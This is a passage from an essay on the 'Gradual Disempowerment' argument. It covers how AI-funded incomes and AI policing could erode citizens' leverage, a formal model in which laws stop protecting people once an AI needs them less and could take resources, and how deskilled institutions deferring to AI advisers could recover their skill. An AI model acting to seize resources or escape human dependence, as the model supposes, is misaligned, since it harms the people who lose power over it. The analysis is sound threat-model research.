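Kulveit and colleagues reply that the usual remedies can move the problem elsewhere. If AI takes people's jobs, the state can tax the AI companies and pay everyone an income. Citizens then depend on the state for their income, but the state no longer needs their taxes, so they have less leverage over it just when they need more. Police forces that use AI could also predict and prevent the protests that have often forced governments to change course. People might clearly see their influence declining and still lack the means to stop it.

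Another reply to the critics is more formal. *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry* (2026) considers whether laws could protect people from AI that doesn't care about them. In its model, such institutions are enough only while

the AI's dependence on people + the cost of conflict to the AI > the share of resources people need

If AI comes to need people less and has less to fear from them, the left side shrinks and the protection eventually fails. After that, laws would still help if an enforcer kept them in force, but that protection would depend entirely on the enforcer's values.

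That result is less useful here than it looks, because it assumes an AI that wants resources and would take them from people. The argument in *Gradual Disempowerment* is meant to hold without that assumption. In its scenario, the left side might never be tested, because no AI would be seeking conflict.

The argument also has six premises. If each had an 80% chance of being true, given the ones before it, the conclusion would have a 26% chance. I wouldn't read much into the number, since a critic can lower it by splitting premises and a defender can raise it by merging them. But the conclusion can be unlikely even if each step is plausible. 80,000 Hours is very uncertain about how likely these scenarios are, and recommends more research. Kulveit and colleagues themselves believe it is still possible to intervene.

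### If the advice stays good and the power can be recovered

If the last two premises are false and the other four hold, there would be no existential catastrophe, but many institutions would still depend on a few advisers they couldn't check. Most of the time, they would probably make better decisions than they do now. But when an adviser was wrong, hundreds of offices would make the same mistake, and the people signing off wouldn't recognise it. This conclusion holds even without much competition, as long as institutions defer for some other reason, such as saving effort.

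The loss of skill would also slow any attempt to take the decisions back. A country might have 5,000 panel members, of whom only 250 can still decide an appeal without the machine. If each skilled member can train two others at a time, and training takes two years, the number of skilled members would triple every two years, from 250 to 750, then 2,250, then 6,750. The country would need about six years to recover. If half of the members had kept the skill, it would need two years.

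Institutions can still address this problem, and how long recovery takes depends heavily on how many people keep the skill. A country with no skilled members left would have to start rebuilding it from old case files and retired judges.
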